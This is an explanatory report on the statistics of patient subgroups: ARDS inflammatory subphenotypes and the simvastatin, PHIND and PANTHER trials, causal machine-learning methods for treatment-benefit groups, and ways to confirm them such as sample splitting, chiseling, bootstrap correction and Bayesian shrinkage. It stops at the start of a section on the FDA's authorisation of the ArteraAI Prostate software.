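$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j f_{jk}(x_j)}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j f_{jm}(x_j)}$$

Here π is the share of all patients in a class, and f is how common the patient's value of measurement j is within that class. Suppose 30% of patients belong to an inflamed class (these figures are invented). In that class, 80% need drugs to support their blood pressure and 80% have a high level of interleukin-6, an inflammatory protein. In the other class, the figures are 25% and 30%. For a patient with both signs, the product is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192 for the inflamed class and 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.0525 for the other, so the probability of belonging to the inflamed class is 0.192/0.2445, or 79%. If the patient also has low blood bicarbonate, a sign of acidic blood found in 70% of the inflamed class and 20% of the other, the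 probability rises to 93%.

The standard model multiplies the terms because it assumes that measurements are unrelated within a class. If low bicarbonate usually accompanies failing blood pressure, the third sign adds less information than the calculation implies, and 93% is too high. High probabilities therefore don't prove that patients fall into two separate types, since patients spread evenly along a scale of severity could also receive them.

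In *Subphenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2014) applied the method to two American trials. ARMA had compared larger and smaller breaths from a ventilator. The researchers left out the 429 patients given larger breaths, which raised mortality, and analysed the other 473. ALVEOLI had 549 patients and compared higher and lower positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The model used clinical measurements and eight blood proteins, all recorded before treatment began.

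The software did not use the outcomes, so it could not pick a group because its death rate happened to be extreme. This made the winner's curse less of a problem than in a search for high-risk patients. Outcomes still influenced the search indirectly, because earlier research had linked all eight proteins to worse results in ARDS. In both trials, one class had more inflammation, more acidic blood and more need for drugs to support blood pressure. This "hyperinflammatory" class contained 33% of the ARMA patients and 26% of the ALVEOLI patients. Within 90 days, 44% of its members died in ARMA and 51% in ALVEOLI, compared with 23% and 19% of the "hypoinflammatory" patients.

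### Two types or more?

The analyst has to decide how many classes to keep. One guide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

In this formula, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of patients and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower result is better. Analysts also test whether a model fits better than one with one fewer class. They check the size of the smallest class too, since a class with only a handful of patients may have arisen by chance in that sample.

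| Classes | ARMA: BIC | P value | Smallest class | ALVEOLI: BIC | P value | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39,948 | 0.036 | 155 | 49,710 | 0.016 | 145 |
| 3 | 39,760 | 0.59 | 46 | 49,384 | 0.58 | 4 |
| 4 | 39,657 | 0.28 | 43 | 49,099 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 5 | 39,584 | 0.64 | 36 | 48,955 | 0.80 | 4 |

The guides disagreed on the number of classes. The BIC kept falling as classes were added, which favours five or more, while the test and the class sizes favoured two. Calfee and colleagues chose two, arguing that if only two classes exist, a model made to find a third will fill it with a few extreme patients. Their argument is reasonable, and the BIC can also keep falling because extra classes account for correlations between measurements. But the choice was a judgement, and other researchers have settled on a different number. *Identification of three classes of acute respiratory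 distress syndrome* (2018) reports three from a latent class analysis of another trial. *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes a cluster analysis of 3,875 patients, using clinical data alone, that also gave three groups. The researchers then looked for these groups in three trials, including ALVEOLI.

In *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, Villar, Szakmany and colleagues (2025) object that nobody has clearly explained why there should be two types. They also suspect that the types merely reflect the body's response to infection, since more than 70% of the patients analysed had sepsis or pneumonia. Neither objection rules out a useful test, because doctors can use a two-way division without knowing whether ARDS has two forms. But a fixed rule must assign the patients, and the division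 must predict something doctors need to know.

Villar and colleagues are only half right that nobody had validated the types in outside patients. Calfee's group found two similar classes in a British and Irish trial using 14 measurements, compared with 35 to 37 in its earlier analyses. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, extended the finding to patients outside trials. However, the researchers fitted a new model to each dataset, so the results show that the pattern recurs but don't externally validate a locked rule. In 2018, Calfee and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove the types were the same from one study to the next.

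### Simvastatin and the missing interaction

The types had predicted death, which made them prognostic subgroups. The claim that patients of each type should be treated differently began with the ALVEOLI trial. Hypoinflammatory patients died more often on higher PEEP (48 of 202, 24%) than on lower PEEP (33 of 202, 16%), while hyperinflammatory patients died less often on higher PEEP (31 of 74, 42%) than on lower PEEP (36 of 71, 51%). The test for interaction between type and PEEP gave P = 0.049. APACHE III, a general severity score, showed no such interaction (P = 0.58), so the types contained information that the score did not.

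The first claim about a drug came from HARP-2, a trial of simvastatin in 540 ARDS patients in the UK and Ireland. Simvastatin lowers cholesterol and reduces inflammation. *One syndrome, many diseases*, a review of drug treatment in ARDS, reports that an earlier trial had linked simvastatin to less inflammation and organ dysfunction, but that HARP-2 found no benefit in days off the ventilator or in mortality. Calfee's group predicted that the hyperinflammatory patients would respond better, and in 2018 it divided the HARP-2 patients into the two types.

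| Type | Deaths by day 28, simvastatin | Deaths by day 28, placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflammatory | 27 of 84 (32%) | 46 of 102 (45%) | 0.58 (0.32–1.05) |
| Hypoinflammatory | 30 of 175 (17%) | 29 of 178 (16%) | 1.06 (0.61–1.86) |

Calfee and colleagues reported significantly better survival with simvastatin in the hyperinflammatory group (P = 0.008). That figure comes from a log-rank test, which compares survival curves and so accounts for when patients died. A simple comparison of the deaths in the table gives P of about 0.07, so the strength of the evidence within this group depends a good deal on the choice of test.

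Even a convincing result in one group would not show that the treatment effect differs between the groups. The test within the hyperinflammatory group compares that group's odds ratio with 1, not with the other group's odds ratio. Suppose a drug works equally well in two groups, and the trial has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each. Half the time, exactly one of the two results will be significant, and the drug will appear to work in only one kind of patient.

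An interaction test compares the two effects with each other. On the logarithmic scale, the standard errors of the odds ratios in the table are 0.307 and 0.285, which gives

$$z = \frac{\ln 0.577 - \ln 1.063}{\sqrt{0.307^2 + 0.285^2}} = \frac{-0.61}{0.42} = -1.46$$

and P = 0.14, the value Calfee and colleagues report. For days alive and off the ventilator, the interaction P value was 0.15. The drug's odds ratio in hyperinflammatory patients was 0.54 times its odds ratio in the others, but the 95% interval for that comparison runs from 0.24 to 1.23. The data fit a much larger benefit in hyperinflammatory patients, and they also fit no difference at all. The researchers put the 0.008 in the paper's abstract and the interaction test only in the main text.

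The abstract also gives P < 0.0001 for a comparison of survival across all four combinations of type and treatment. This is little evidence about simvastatin's effect, because hyperinflammatory patients died more than twice as often as the others overall. The four survival curves would therefore have differed even if the drug had no effect.

In ALVEOLI, by contrast, neither within-group difference in mortality was significant (simple comparisons give P of about 0.06 and 0.29), but the differences were in opposite directions and the interaction just reached significance. A review, *ARDS Subphenotypes*, tabulates the treatment results by type. It marks as significant the interaction for PEEP and one from a trial of how much fluid to give patients, but not the one for simvastatin.

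Calfee's group defended the comparison by pointing out that it had tested only one way of dividing the patients, had a biological reason to expect the result, and had already seen the types respond differently to PEEP and fluids. These are good answers to the charge of searching until something turned up, but they don't supply the missing evidence of a difference. The non-significant interaction is also only weak evidence against one. If the true difference were the one observed in HARP-2, a trial of that size would have had only about a 31% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would take roughly 2,000 patients. The researchers wanted a new randomised trial before anyone made treatment recommendations.

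### A second statin, with no effect

SAILS, an American trial, compared another statin, rosuvastatin, with placebo in patients whose ARDS came from infection. *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes* (2018) reports that two classes again best fitted the data from the trial's 745 patients. The 40% of patients who were hyperinflammatory again died more often, but they did no better on rosuvastatin than on placebo.

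The simplest explanation is that the HARP-2 result was due to chance. The biological argument for it was that statins reduce inflammation, so rosuvastatin should have helped as well.

The other explanation is that the two drugs act differently. Simvastatin dissolves in fat and enters many kinds of cell, while rosuvastatin dissolves in water and acts mostly in the liver. Some laboratory evidence suggests the drugs differ in a way that matters in ARDS. *Baseline plasma IL-18 may predict simvastatin treatment response in patients with ARDS* reports that simvastatin, but not rosuvastatin, reduced the activity of the inflammasome, a protein complex that drives inflammation, in human immune cells. The trials also enrolled different patients, since SAILS required an infection. The existing data cannot settle any of this, because no trial has compared the two statins in the same kind of patient.

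Searching old trials further mostly adds new candidate subgroups. The interleukin-18 researchers also reanalysed HARP-2 and found that simvastatin may reduce deaths in patients with a high level of that protein. This is a second subgroup from the same trial, so it can't independently confirm the first. Zhang and Qiu (2020), in *Derivation of "specific population who could benefit from rosuvastatin"*, sorted 585 SAILS patients into four clusters and reported that rosuvastatin greatly reduced deaths in one of them (P = 0.027). If the drug did nothing, four such tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result in its favour. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.09, an implausibly large benefit, to 0.93, almost no benefit.

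### PHIND: the types at the bedside

Until recently, doctors could not use the types to guide treatment, because researchers assigned patients to them using stored blood, long after the trials had ended. The full model also needed dozens of measurements. Calfee's group found in 2014 that three of them could reproduce its classes well, and researchers later settled on interleukin-6, soluble TNF receptor-1 (another inflammatory protein) and bicarbonate. A fixed formula turns the three values into a probability that the patient is hyperinflammatory.

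*Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (2026) reports a prospective test of that formula in 30 centres in the UK and Ireland. Between November 2019 and September 2023, investigators enrolled adults within 72 hours of the onset of ARDS or a related form of lung failure. A benchtop analyser measured the two proteins in about an hour. According to the Northern Ireland Clinical Trials Unit's *PHIND Statistical Plan* (2024), clinical and research staff did not learn which type a patient had. Otherwise, doctors might have treated hyperinflammatory patients differently or stopped treatment sooner.

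The formula classified 89 of 490 patients as hyperinflammatory. Within 60 days, 45 of 88 hyperinflammatory patients (51%) died, compared with 111 of 398 hypoinflammatory patients (28%). The difference was 23 percentage points, and the investigators had designed the study to detect one of 15. The risk ratio was 1.8, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.4, and an association remained after adjustment for other characteristics.

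PHIND answers one of Villar and colleagues' objections, that the types are hard to identify at the bedside in real time. It also provides a locked rule that separated new patients by risk, which the repeated latent class analyses could not provide. The hypoinflammatory type is still not safe, since 71% of the deaths occurred in that group. PHIND also does not show that the types need different treatment, because the investigators observed patients without assigning treatments.

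Randox Laboratories, which makes the analyser, was one of the study's three funders. Its involvement is unlikely to explain the gap in mortality, because deaths are hard to miscount and staff did not know the classifications. The funding is more reason for caution about whether the analyser works well enough for routine hospital use, since Randox has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### PANTHER: randomising within each type

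PANTHER is the trial that Calfee's group had asked for. Investigators measure the two proteins and bicarbonate, classify each patient, and randomly assign patients of both types to simvastatin, baricitinib (an anti-inflammatory drug also used for rheumatoid arthritis) or usual care. Patients must join within 48 hours of diagnosis. The main outcome is how many of the first 28 days a patient spends alive and without support for breathing or circulation.

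ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), the trial's public registry entry, gives a UK target of 1,563 patients and an end date of May 2029. In September 2026 it listed the trial as recruiting. UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure*, an undated listing, describes the US part, with about 300 patients expected, as not yet accepting them.

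The stopping rules apply separately to each type. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* describes a Bayesian design with triggers for efficacy and futility that the investigators set in advance. In such designs, statisticians regularly recalculate the probability that a drug is better than usual care. They stop testing the drug when that probability is high enough to count as success, or when success is too unlikely to justify continuing. Investigators could therefore stop testing simvastatin in hypoinflammatory patients but continue testing it in the others. The US investigators have not fixed a sample size, but they have set a maximum for the first drugs and can add new drugs or types later. They classify patients with an existing formula, unlike investigators in an adaptive enrichment trial that retrains its algorithm along the way.

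The UK trial may have too few hyperinflammatory patients to detect a fall in mortality like the one seen in HARP-2, from 45% to 32%. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 220 of them on simvastatin and 220 on usual care. If the trial reaches its target and 18% of its patients are hyperinflammatory, as in PHIND, it will have about 95 in each of the three groups. Counting days without organ support gives more information per patient than counting deaths, so the trial may detect a benefit with fewer patients. But a drug could do well on that measure by speeding the recovery of survivors without saving many lives.

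Doctors in PANTHER know which drug a patient is taking, and their decisions about when to take the patient off a ventilator affect the main outcome. Enthusiasm for simvastatin could therefore make the drug look better than it is. In the US part, neither patients nor clinical teams know the patient's type, so any such bias should be similar in both types, which protects the comparison between them. The US investigators use a different analyser from the one in PHIND. If the two machines give different readings on the same blood, some patients near the cut-off will be assigned a different type, and PHIND's results will not fully apply to them.

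Before the PHIND results appeared, Villar and colleagues called the use of simvastatin in PANTHER questionable until researchers had better defined who might benefit. They also pointed out that a patient's condition can change markedly within a day of good routine care, so the type measured at the start may not last. These are reasons to doubt that the trial will succeed, but weaker reasons not to run it, since randomising patients of both types is the most direct way to find out whether the classification helps in choosing a drug.

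If simvastatin clearly beats usual care in hyperinflammatory patients in the trial, doctors can reasonably give it to them whether or not the interaction test is significant. To withhold it from hypoinflammatory patients, doctors need evidence about that group, such as an interval estimate of the drug's effect narrow enough to exclude a worthwhile benefit.

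## Machine-learned treatment-benefit groups and ways to confirm them

Causal machine learning searches directly for differences in how patients respond to treatment, unlike the software that divided ARDS patients into two types without using response data. An analyst gives the software data from a finished trial, and it uses each patient's characteristics before treatment to predict how much that patient would benefit. The analyst can then group the patients with the highest predicted benefit as a treatment-benefit group, which amounts to claiming a predictive subgroup.

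Researchers cannot check a predicted treatment benefit for a single patient, because each patient either had the treatment or did not. They can only group patients with similar predictions, preferably patients whose data were not used to train the model, and compare the treated with the untreated within each group.

### How a causal forest works

A causal forest is one of the most widely used of these methods. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into small groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The software builds and uses it in five steps:

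1. It draws a random subsample of the trial's patients and divides the subsample in two.
2. In the first half, it tries many ways of separating patients, such as by age above or below 70, and keeps the one that makes the treatment effect differ most between the two sides. It then splits each side again, and stops when the groups become small.
3. It sorts the second half into the same groups and uses only these patients to estimate the treatment effect in each group.
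4. It repeats the first three steps with new subsamples, often thousands of times.
5. For a new patient, it finds the trial patients who most often land in the same groups, and compares the treated with the untreated among them.

Statisticians call the third step honesty. Each tree uses different patients to choose its splits and to make its estimates, so luck in choosing a split can't carry over into that tree's estimates. But a patient used only for estimates in one tree helps choose the splits in another, so no patients are left to test the finished forest. Picking out the patients or groups with the highest predictions is also a new selection, which exaggerates their benefit. León and Anderson point out that honesty and similar safeguards don't correct this exaggeration.

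### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 methods on two large trials of aspirin soon after a stroke. The International Stroke Trial compared aspirin with no aspirin in 19,435 patients, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial compared it with a placebo in 21,106. Some of the methods fit ordinary prediction models to treated and untreated patients and take the difference between the predictions. Others, including the causal forest, use trees designed to find varying treatment effects, and two use neural networks.

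The researchers trained each method on a random two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. They also trained each method on one trial and tested it on the other. The models could use 16 characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Within the international trial, they could use three more.

One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted benefit. It then compares two pairs at a time and measures how often the pair with the higher predicted benefit also had the larger observed benefit. Guessing scores 0.5. Another measure, a pseudo R-squared, compares the predictions with predicting the average effect for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average, and a negative score is worse. The table shows results for five of the methods on the international trial,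 where the outcome was death or dependency at six months.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R², training | Pseudo R², test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for treated and untreated | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
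| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

The random forests seemed to rank patients almost perfectly in the training data but did no better than chance in the test data. Of the 16 methods with a pseudo R-squared, 14 had a negative score on the test patients, meaning that their predictions were worse than assuming aspirin had the same effect on everyone. A third measure, which replaces the pairing with a probability model, changed little for most methods, but it depends less directly on what happened to comparable patients. Chen and colleagues concluded that none of the 17 methods performed reliably, within a trial or across trials.

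The last method in the table held up well on this trial. It first estimates each patient's benefit from models of the treated and untreated groups, then refines the estimates in a second round. But picking the best of 17 methods is itself a form of selection, and the researchers report that all the methods showed discrepancies in the cross-trial tests.

Test scores near 0.5 do not prove that the methods missed something useful, because there may have been little variation to find. Aspirin reduced death or dependency by only about one percentage point on average in these trials. Suppose it lowered the risk from 63% to 61% in half of patients and did nothing for the others. Even a model that identified each patient's half perfectly would score only about 0.51 when comparing pairs from different halves, because chance largely determines each patient's outcome. With about 6,000 test patients,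 the standard error of the score is roughly 0.01. The results are strong evidence that the methods found patterns that weren't there, but weaker evidence that they would miss a large difference.

Chen and colleagues partly fill this gap by simulating trials of 20,000 patients in which the treatment effect did vary. The causal forest estimated the individual effects poorly. Logistic regression recovered them when its formula matched the one that had generated the data, but in real trials nobody knows the right formula.

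The researchers also show why two common checks are misleading. For most methods, the predicted effects had a similar range in the training and test patients. This shows only that the model behaves consistently, because the check doesn't compare predicted effects with observed ones. Even simple models also predicted accurately who would die or become dependent, but this prognostic accuracy doesn't show that a model can identify which patients aspirin helps.

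### A better result with diabetes drugs

In 2023 Ashwini Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues reported a more encouraging test. They used data from about 1,400 participants in randomised trials to predict who would benefit more from an SGLT2 inhibitor than from a DPP-4 inhibitor, two kinds of diabetes drug. They then checked the predictions against the records of nearly 19,000 UK primary care patients. A penalised regression, which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, predicted differences in blood-sugar control that agreed well with the observed differences. A causal forest's predictions agreed less well.

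This problem was easier for two reasons. The researchers measured the change in long-term blood sugar, which gives more information per patient than whether someone died or became dependent. And because SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, there was reason to expect a larger effect in people with high blood sugar and healthy kidneys.

The check used new patients in ordinary practice, so it could show whether the predictions depended on peculiarities of the original trials. But doctors had chosen which drug each patient received, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The agreement is good evidence that the predictions hold in UK practice, though a randomised comparison would have been more convincing.

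### Splitting one trial in two

Researchers often have no second dataset, so they search for subgroups in one half of the trial data and hold out the other half to test them. This works with any search method, however complicated.

Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in some group at the one-sided 5% level when the analyst uses every patient. With half the patients, the chance falls to about 55%. The search also has only half the data to learn from, so it may pick a poor group. Using more patients for either task leaves fewer for the other. The adaptive signature design has the same problem.

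Watson and Holmes make fuller use of the data by splitting it many times. In each round, they train one model on each half and use it to predict the best treatment for patients in the other half. They pool the patients predicted to do better on the new treatment than on the standard one, and compare those who happened to get the new treatment with those who didn't. A thousand rounds give a thousand P values. One valid way to combine them is to double the median. If no group would benefit from switching, a single P value has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.025, so the chance that at least half of them do is at most 5%.

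Watson and Holmes applied the method to a trial of two malaria drugs, quinine and artesunate, in Asian adults with severe disease. They found no evidence of a group that would do better on quinine, but strong evidence that the advantage of artesunate varied. It was larger in patients with many young parasites in their blood. But each round produces a different group, so the combined P value tests whether the search finds anything real and does not confirm any one definition that a doctor could use.

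Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, also object that splitting halves the sample. They study sets of people matched on background characteristics, with one treated person in each set. They keep the whole sample and hide part of the information about each candidate group, such as whether the treated person did better in the pair with the largest difference. The analyst uses the rest of the data to pick promising groups, then uses the hidden part to control the false discovery rate among the groups reported.

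Their method also allows for a stated amount of unmeasured confounding. If hidden differences could make one pair member's odds of treatment up to 1.5 times the other's, the treated member could come out ahead up to 60% of the time even when the treatment does nothing. The test is then whether the treated member comes out ahead more than 60% of the time. In data on college education and income, the method selected more groups than competing methods did.

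### Chiseling: shrinking a group without looking inside it

In ordinary splitting, once the analyst has fixed a group, the test patients outside it go unused. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) uses them to improve the group's definition before the test.

The analyst begins with everyone, chooses a cut-off for the average benefit and sets α, the acceptable chance of a false report. Then the analyst:

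1. Decides which patients to remove first, using earlier research or a small random sample of the trial's results.
2. Shrinks the group until at least one patient falls outside it, and looks at that patient's outcome.
3. Updates the prediction with the new information and shrinks the group again. Nobody can re-enter.
4. Tests the remaining group when it looks promising, spending part of the error budget.
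5. Reports the group and stops if the test succeeds. Otherwise the analyst keeps shrinking and testing until the budget or the patients run out.

The test is valid because the analyst moves the group's boundary using only outcomes from patients outside the group. The patients inside therefore still behave like a random sample of people who fit the group's definition. Cheng and colleagues call such a group "untarnished". The prediction can come from any algorithm. A bad prediction leads to a bad group, which will probably fail the test, but the test is still valid.

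If the tests use levels α₀, α₁ and so on up to αₘ, the budget must satisfy

$$1 - (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_m) \le \alpha.$$

Each later test also has to allow for the failure of the earlier ones. Writing R for the reported group, μ(R) for its true average benefit and c for the cut-off, the guarantee is

$$P(\mu(R) \le c) \le \alpha.$$

Reporting no group does not count as an error.

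Suppose that 60 people with migraine have each tried a new drug and an old one, in random order, and recorded which worked better. An analyst wants to find a group in which more than half do better on the new drug, testing at α = 5%. The analyst opens 20 of the records at random and leaves the other 40 closed. In those 20, the new drug seems to have worked better for younger people.

The analyst now removes people starting with the oldest, opening each record and updating the prediction. After ten removals, the model predicts that the new drug is better for everyone left. The analyst tests these 30 people, allowing a 2.5% chance of a false positive out of the total error budget. If the drugs were equally good, 21 or more people would favour the new one 2.1% of the time, so 21 are needed to pass. Only 20 do, so the test fails, and the analyst learns nothing else about the people still in the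 group.

The unspent budget is 1 − 0.95/0.975, or about 2.56%. The analyst removes six more people, two of whom did better on the new drug, and tests the remaining 24. Of these, 18 did better on the new drug. Without the earlier test, the probability of 18 or more by chance would be 1.1%. But because the earlier test failed, at most 20 of the 30 did better on the new drug, so at most 18 of these 24 could have. Accounting for this lowers the probability to 0.8%, which is within the budget, so the analyst reports the group, defined by its age limit.

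Ordinary trials give each patient only one treatment. When patients have an equal chance of either, Cheng and colleagues double every outcome and reverse the sign of those from untreated patients. The average of these numbers estimates the treatment effect, so the same procedure applies. The guarantee holds at any sample size for yes-or-no outcomes like those in the migraine example, but for treatment effects calculated by doubling, it is approximate and requires the tested groups to be reasonably large.

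Cheng and colleagues judged the methods by how far a group's average benefit exceeded the cut-off, multiplied by the group's share of the population. In simulated trials where the ideal group made up between 1% and 50% of patients, chiseling's best result was 20% to 59% higher than that of the next-best method. They also simulated trials in which a treatment helped some patients and did nothing for the rest. Chiseling used half its budget to test everyone before it began to shrink the group. It scored about twice as high as a single test of the whole trial when only a tenth of patients responded, but lower than the single test when everyone did.

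They then analysed an experiment in the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their views. Respondents were about 35 percentage points more likely to support government spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". Using 36,501 responses, they looked for a group in which the wording made a difference of more than 45 points. They found one, containing about 4% of respondents, with an observed difference of 50 points. Because they reported the group only after it passed a test, 50 is probably somewhat too high. Chiseling supports the claim that the difference exceeds 45 points, but Cheng and colleagues say that estimating its size needs more work.

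The guarantee limits how often a search reports a false group, which is different from the chance that a reported group is false. Suppose 10 of 100 trials contain a group worth finding, and chiseling finds it half the time. That gives five correct reports. If the other 90 trials each have a 5% chance of a false report, they add four or five false ones, so almost half of the reported groups are wrong.

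A reported group also does not have to be predictive. With a cut-off of zero, chiseling can correctly report that a drug helps women under 60 even if it helps everyone else just as much.

### Correcting the estimate after the search

León and Anderson, who work for the drug company Merck, take a different approach. They let the analyst search the whole trial, then estimate how much the search has exaggerated the result. Their method works as follows:

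1. The analyst lists every candidate group, estimates the treatment effect in each and selects a winner, usually the one with the largest effect.
2. The software gives every patient a random weight, as if some had appeared in the trial several times and others not at all. This shifts the estimate for every candidate. Groups that share patients shift together, as they would in a new sample.
3. It applies the selection rule again. The winner may be different, and it will usually be a group that the random weights pushed upwards.
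4. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the push received by the winners. That average estimates the exaggeration, and the analyst subtracts it.
5. It uses the same repetitions to calculate a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about which group would win.

The software can calculate in advance how much each patient affects each estimate, so it doesn't have to refit the trial's statistical model in each repetition. In León and Anderson's two example analyses, full refitting was at least hundreds of times slower.

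The correction removes only part of the bias. In the classifier example from the start of this report, the 40 subgroups each had a true error rate of 10%, but the worst appeared to have a rate of 16.5%. León and Anderson's formula for the remaining bias implies that the correction would subtract about 4.6 points on average, leaving an estimate of 11.9%. The repetitions start from rates that chance has already spread out, so they understate how much of the selected group's lead is due to chance. When one group is far ahead of the others, there is less exaggeration to remove.

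In one set of simulations by León and Anderson, a treatment helped seven-eighths of patients and had no effect on the rest. They used three search methods to look for a group that the treatment harmed. The uncorrected estimates overstated the hazard ratio by 57% to 63%, while the corrected ones were within 10% of the true value. But the searches still declared that a group was harmed in 66%, 70% and, for the causal forest, 98% of the simulated trials. The researchers had deliberately set a lenient threshold for declaring harm, and their correction does not control how often a search declares it falsely. They recommend that analysts estimate this false-alarm rate by simulation and report it with the corrected effect.

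The method works best when the analyst fixes the list of candidate groups without looking at outcomes, for example by cutting every characteristic at its quartiles. If the list comes from a causal forest, León and Anderson describe the result as "exact conditional on the proposed family", meaning that in large samples it matches a full resampling of the selection among the listed groups. The repetitions do not rebuild the forest, even though a different sample would have produced different candidate groups. Neither the correction nor the interval accounts for this variation, and it is unclear from theory alone whether the interval is too wide or too narrow as a result. In simulations with a group for which treatment was truly harmful, coverage was close to the intended level only when the list was fixed.

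### When a Bayesian model can reuse its data

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes which effects are plausible before anyone sees the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, argue that such an analysis can use the same patients to find subgroups and to estimate treatment effects within them. On this view, the analyst uses the data once, to update the prior, and picking out a subgroup is a way of summarising the posterior.

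This works by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. In the version of the classifier example where the true error rates varied, the worst subgroup had an observed error rate of about 19%. A prior with the correct spread halves the excess over 10% and gives an estimate of about 14.6%, in line with the rate expected in new cases. A flat prior, which treats large and small differences as equally plausible, leaves the estimate at 19%.

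The guarantee holds on average over the prior. If the true effects were drawn from that prior, 95% intervals would contain the true subgroup effect 95% of the time, however the analyst had chosen the subgroup. For any particular set of true effects, coverage can be much worse. Alam and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that favors modest differences, with their likely size estimated from the data.

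They tested this on simulated trials of 600 patients, with treatment effects that ranged from identical to very different. Under flat priors, coverage was well below 95% when the true differences were small. Priors that strongly favored small differences failed when the true differences were large. The recommended prior reached 95% coverage across the whole range.

In another simulation, they compared Bayesian models fitted to 1,000 patients with methods that estimated the subgroup effects in 500 additional patients. The separate sample gave reliable intervals, but they were much wider than the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the true effects well, provided the model was well specified, meaning it could represent how patients' characteristics affected their outcomes.

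Alam and colleagues generated the true effects for this comparison from the same types of models they were testing. In the trials of 600 patients, both the truth and the fitted model were linear. The simulations therefore show that reuse can work when the model's assumptions are about right. An analyst with a real trial can't be sure they are, and Alam and colleagues found that reasonable methods estimated very different amounts of variation in treatment effect from the same data.

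They also applied their approach to data on 548 people from a trial of the diabetes drug canagliflozin. The model divided patients mainly by race and starting blood sugar. The treatment effect differed between two of the resulting groups by 0.55 percentage points of glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar (95% interval 0.18 to 0.91). If the model and prior are right, that interval already accounts for the search for groups. A test on separate patients would not depend on either assumption.

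### The population behind the guarantee

All of these methods account for chance variation in samples from one population. The proof for chiseling assumes that patients are independent draws from the population in which the group's benefit will matter. Random reweighting has the same limit as a holdout set, because it only changes how much each existing patient counts. A Bayesian model could include differences between hospitals, but with data from one hospital, the size of those differences would have to come from the prior.

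A correctly confirmed group can therefore be wrong for another hospital. Suppose a drug helps women over 60 by 10 percentage points if their kidneys are healthy and harms them by 5 points if they are not. In a trial where 80% of these women have healthy kidneys, their average benefit is 7 points, and any of these methods would confirm it if the trial were large enough. At a hospital where only 30% have healthy kidneys, the drug harms the same group by half a point on average. The same could happen at the original hospital if its patients changed over the years.

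## ArteraAI Prostate and the rules for AI medical devices

On 31 July 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, software that analyses images of a prostate biopsy and places the patient in a low-, intermediate- or high-risk group. A neural network derives the group from patterns in the images, so a doctor can't work it out by hand. The main way to judge the groups is therefore to see what happened to the patients in them.

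The FDA authorised a prognostic claim, that cancer spreads more often in some groups than in others. The developer, Artera, also sells a test that it claims can predict which patients benefit from hormone therapy. Artera has evidence from a randomised trial for this predictive claim, but the authorisation does not cover the claim.

### From biopsy to risk group

A pathologist finds cancer in the biopsy and gives it a Gleason score, which is higher when the tissue looks less like normal prostate. A laboratory scans the slides with the highest Gleason score and uploads the images. The software extracts features from the images, combines them into a raw score, and compares that score with two fixed cut-offs. It classes patients at or below the lower cut-off as low risk, those above the upper cut-off as high risk, and the rest as intermediate risk.

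Artera trained the software on slides from randomised trials and other clinical studies. According to the FDA, 1,133 patients in the training data had developed distant metastases (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) and 931 had died of prostate cancer. The algorithm is locked. Doctors can enter clinical details for the printed report, but these don't affect the score.

When several slides share the highest Gleason score, the software analyses them all and reports the highest risk category found. This is cautious, but it gives patients with more slides more chances of a high result. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a check of 15 such patients, one of whom had slides in different risk categories.

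### What the FDA required

Artera used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also sets rules, called special controls, for later devices of the same type. The FDA (2025) named this type "software algorithm device analyzing digital images for cancer prognosis" and put its rules in 21 CFR 864.3755.

The rules require clinical data from a population like the one the device is intended for, and these data "must be independent of the data used in the development of the device". The developer must analyse results in relevant population groups. The label must also describe when the device may fail or perform less well, such as on poor images or in "certain subpopulations".

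The order's requirements for confirmation data and failure subgroups don't include numbers, such as how many patients a population group must contain or how well the device must perform in it. The order also does not require a prospective study.

### The validation study

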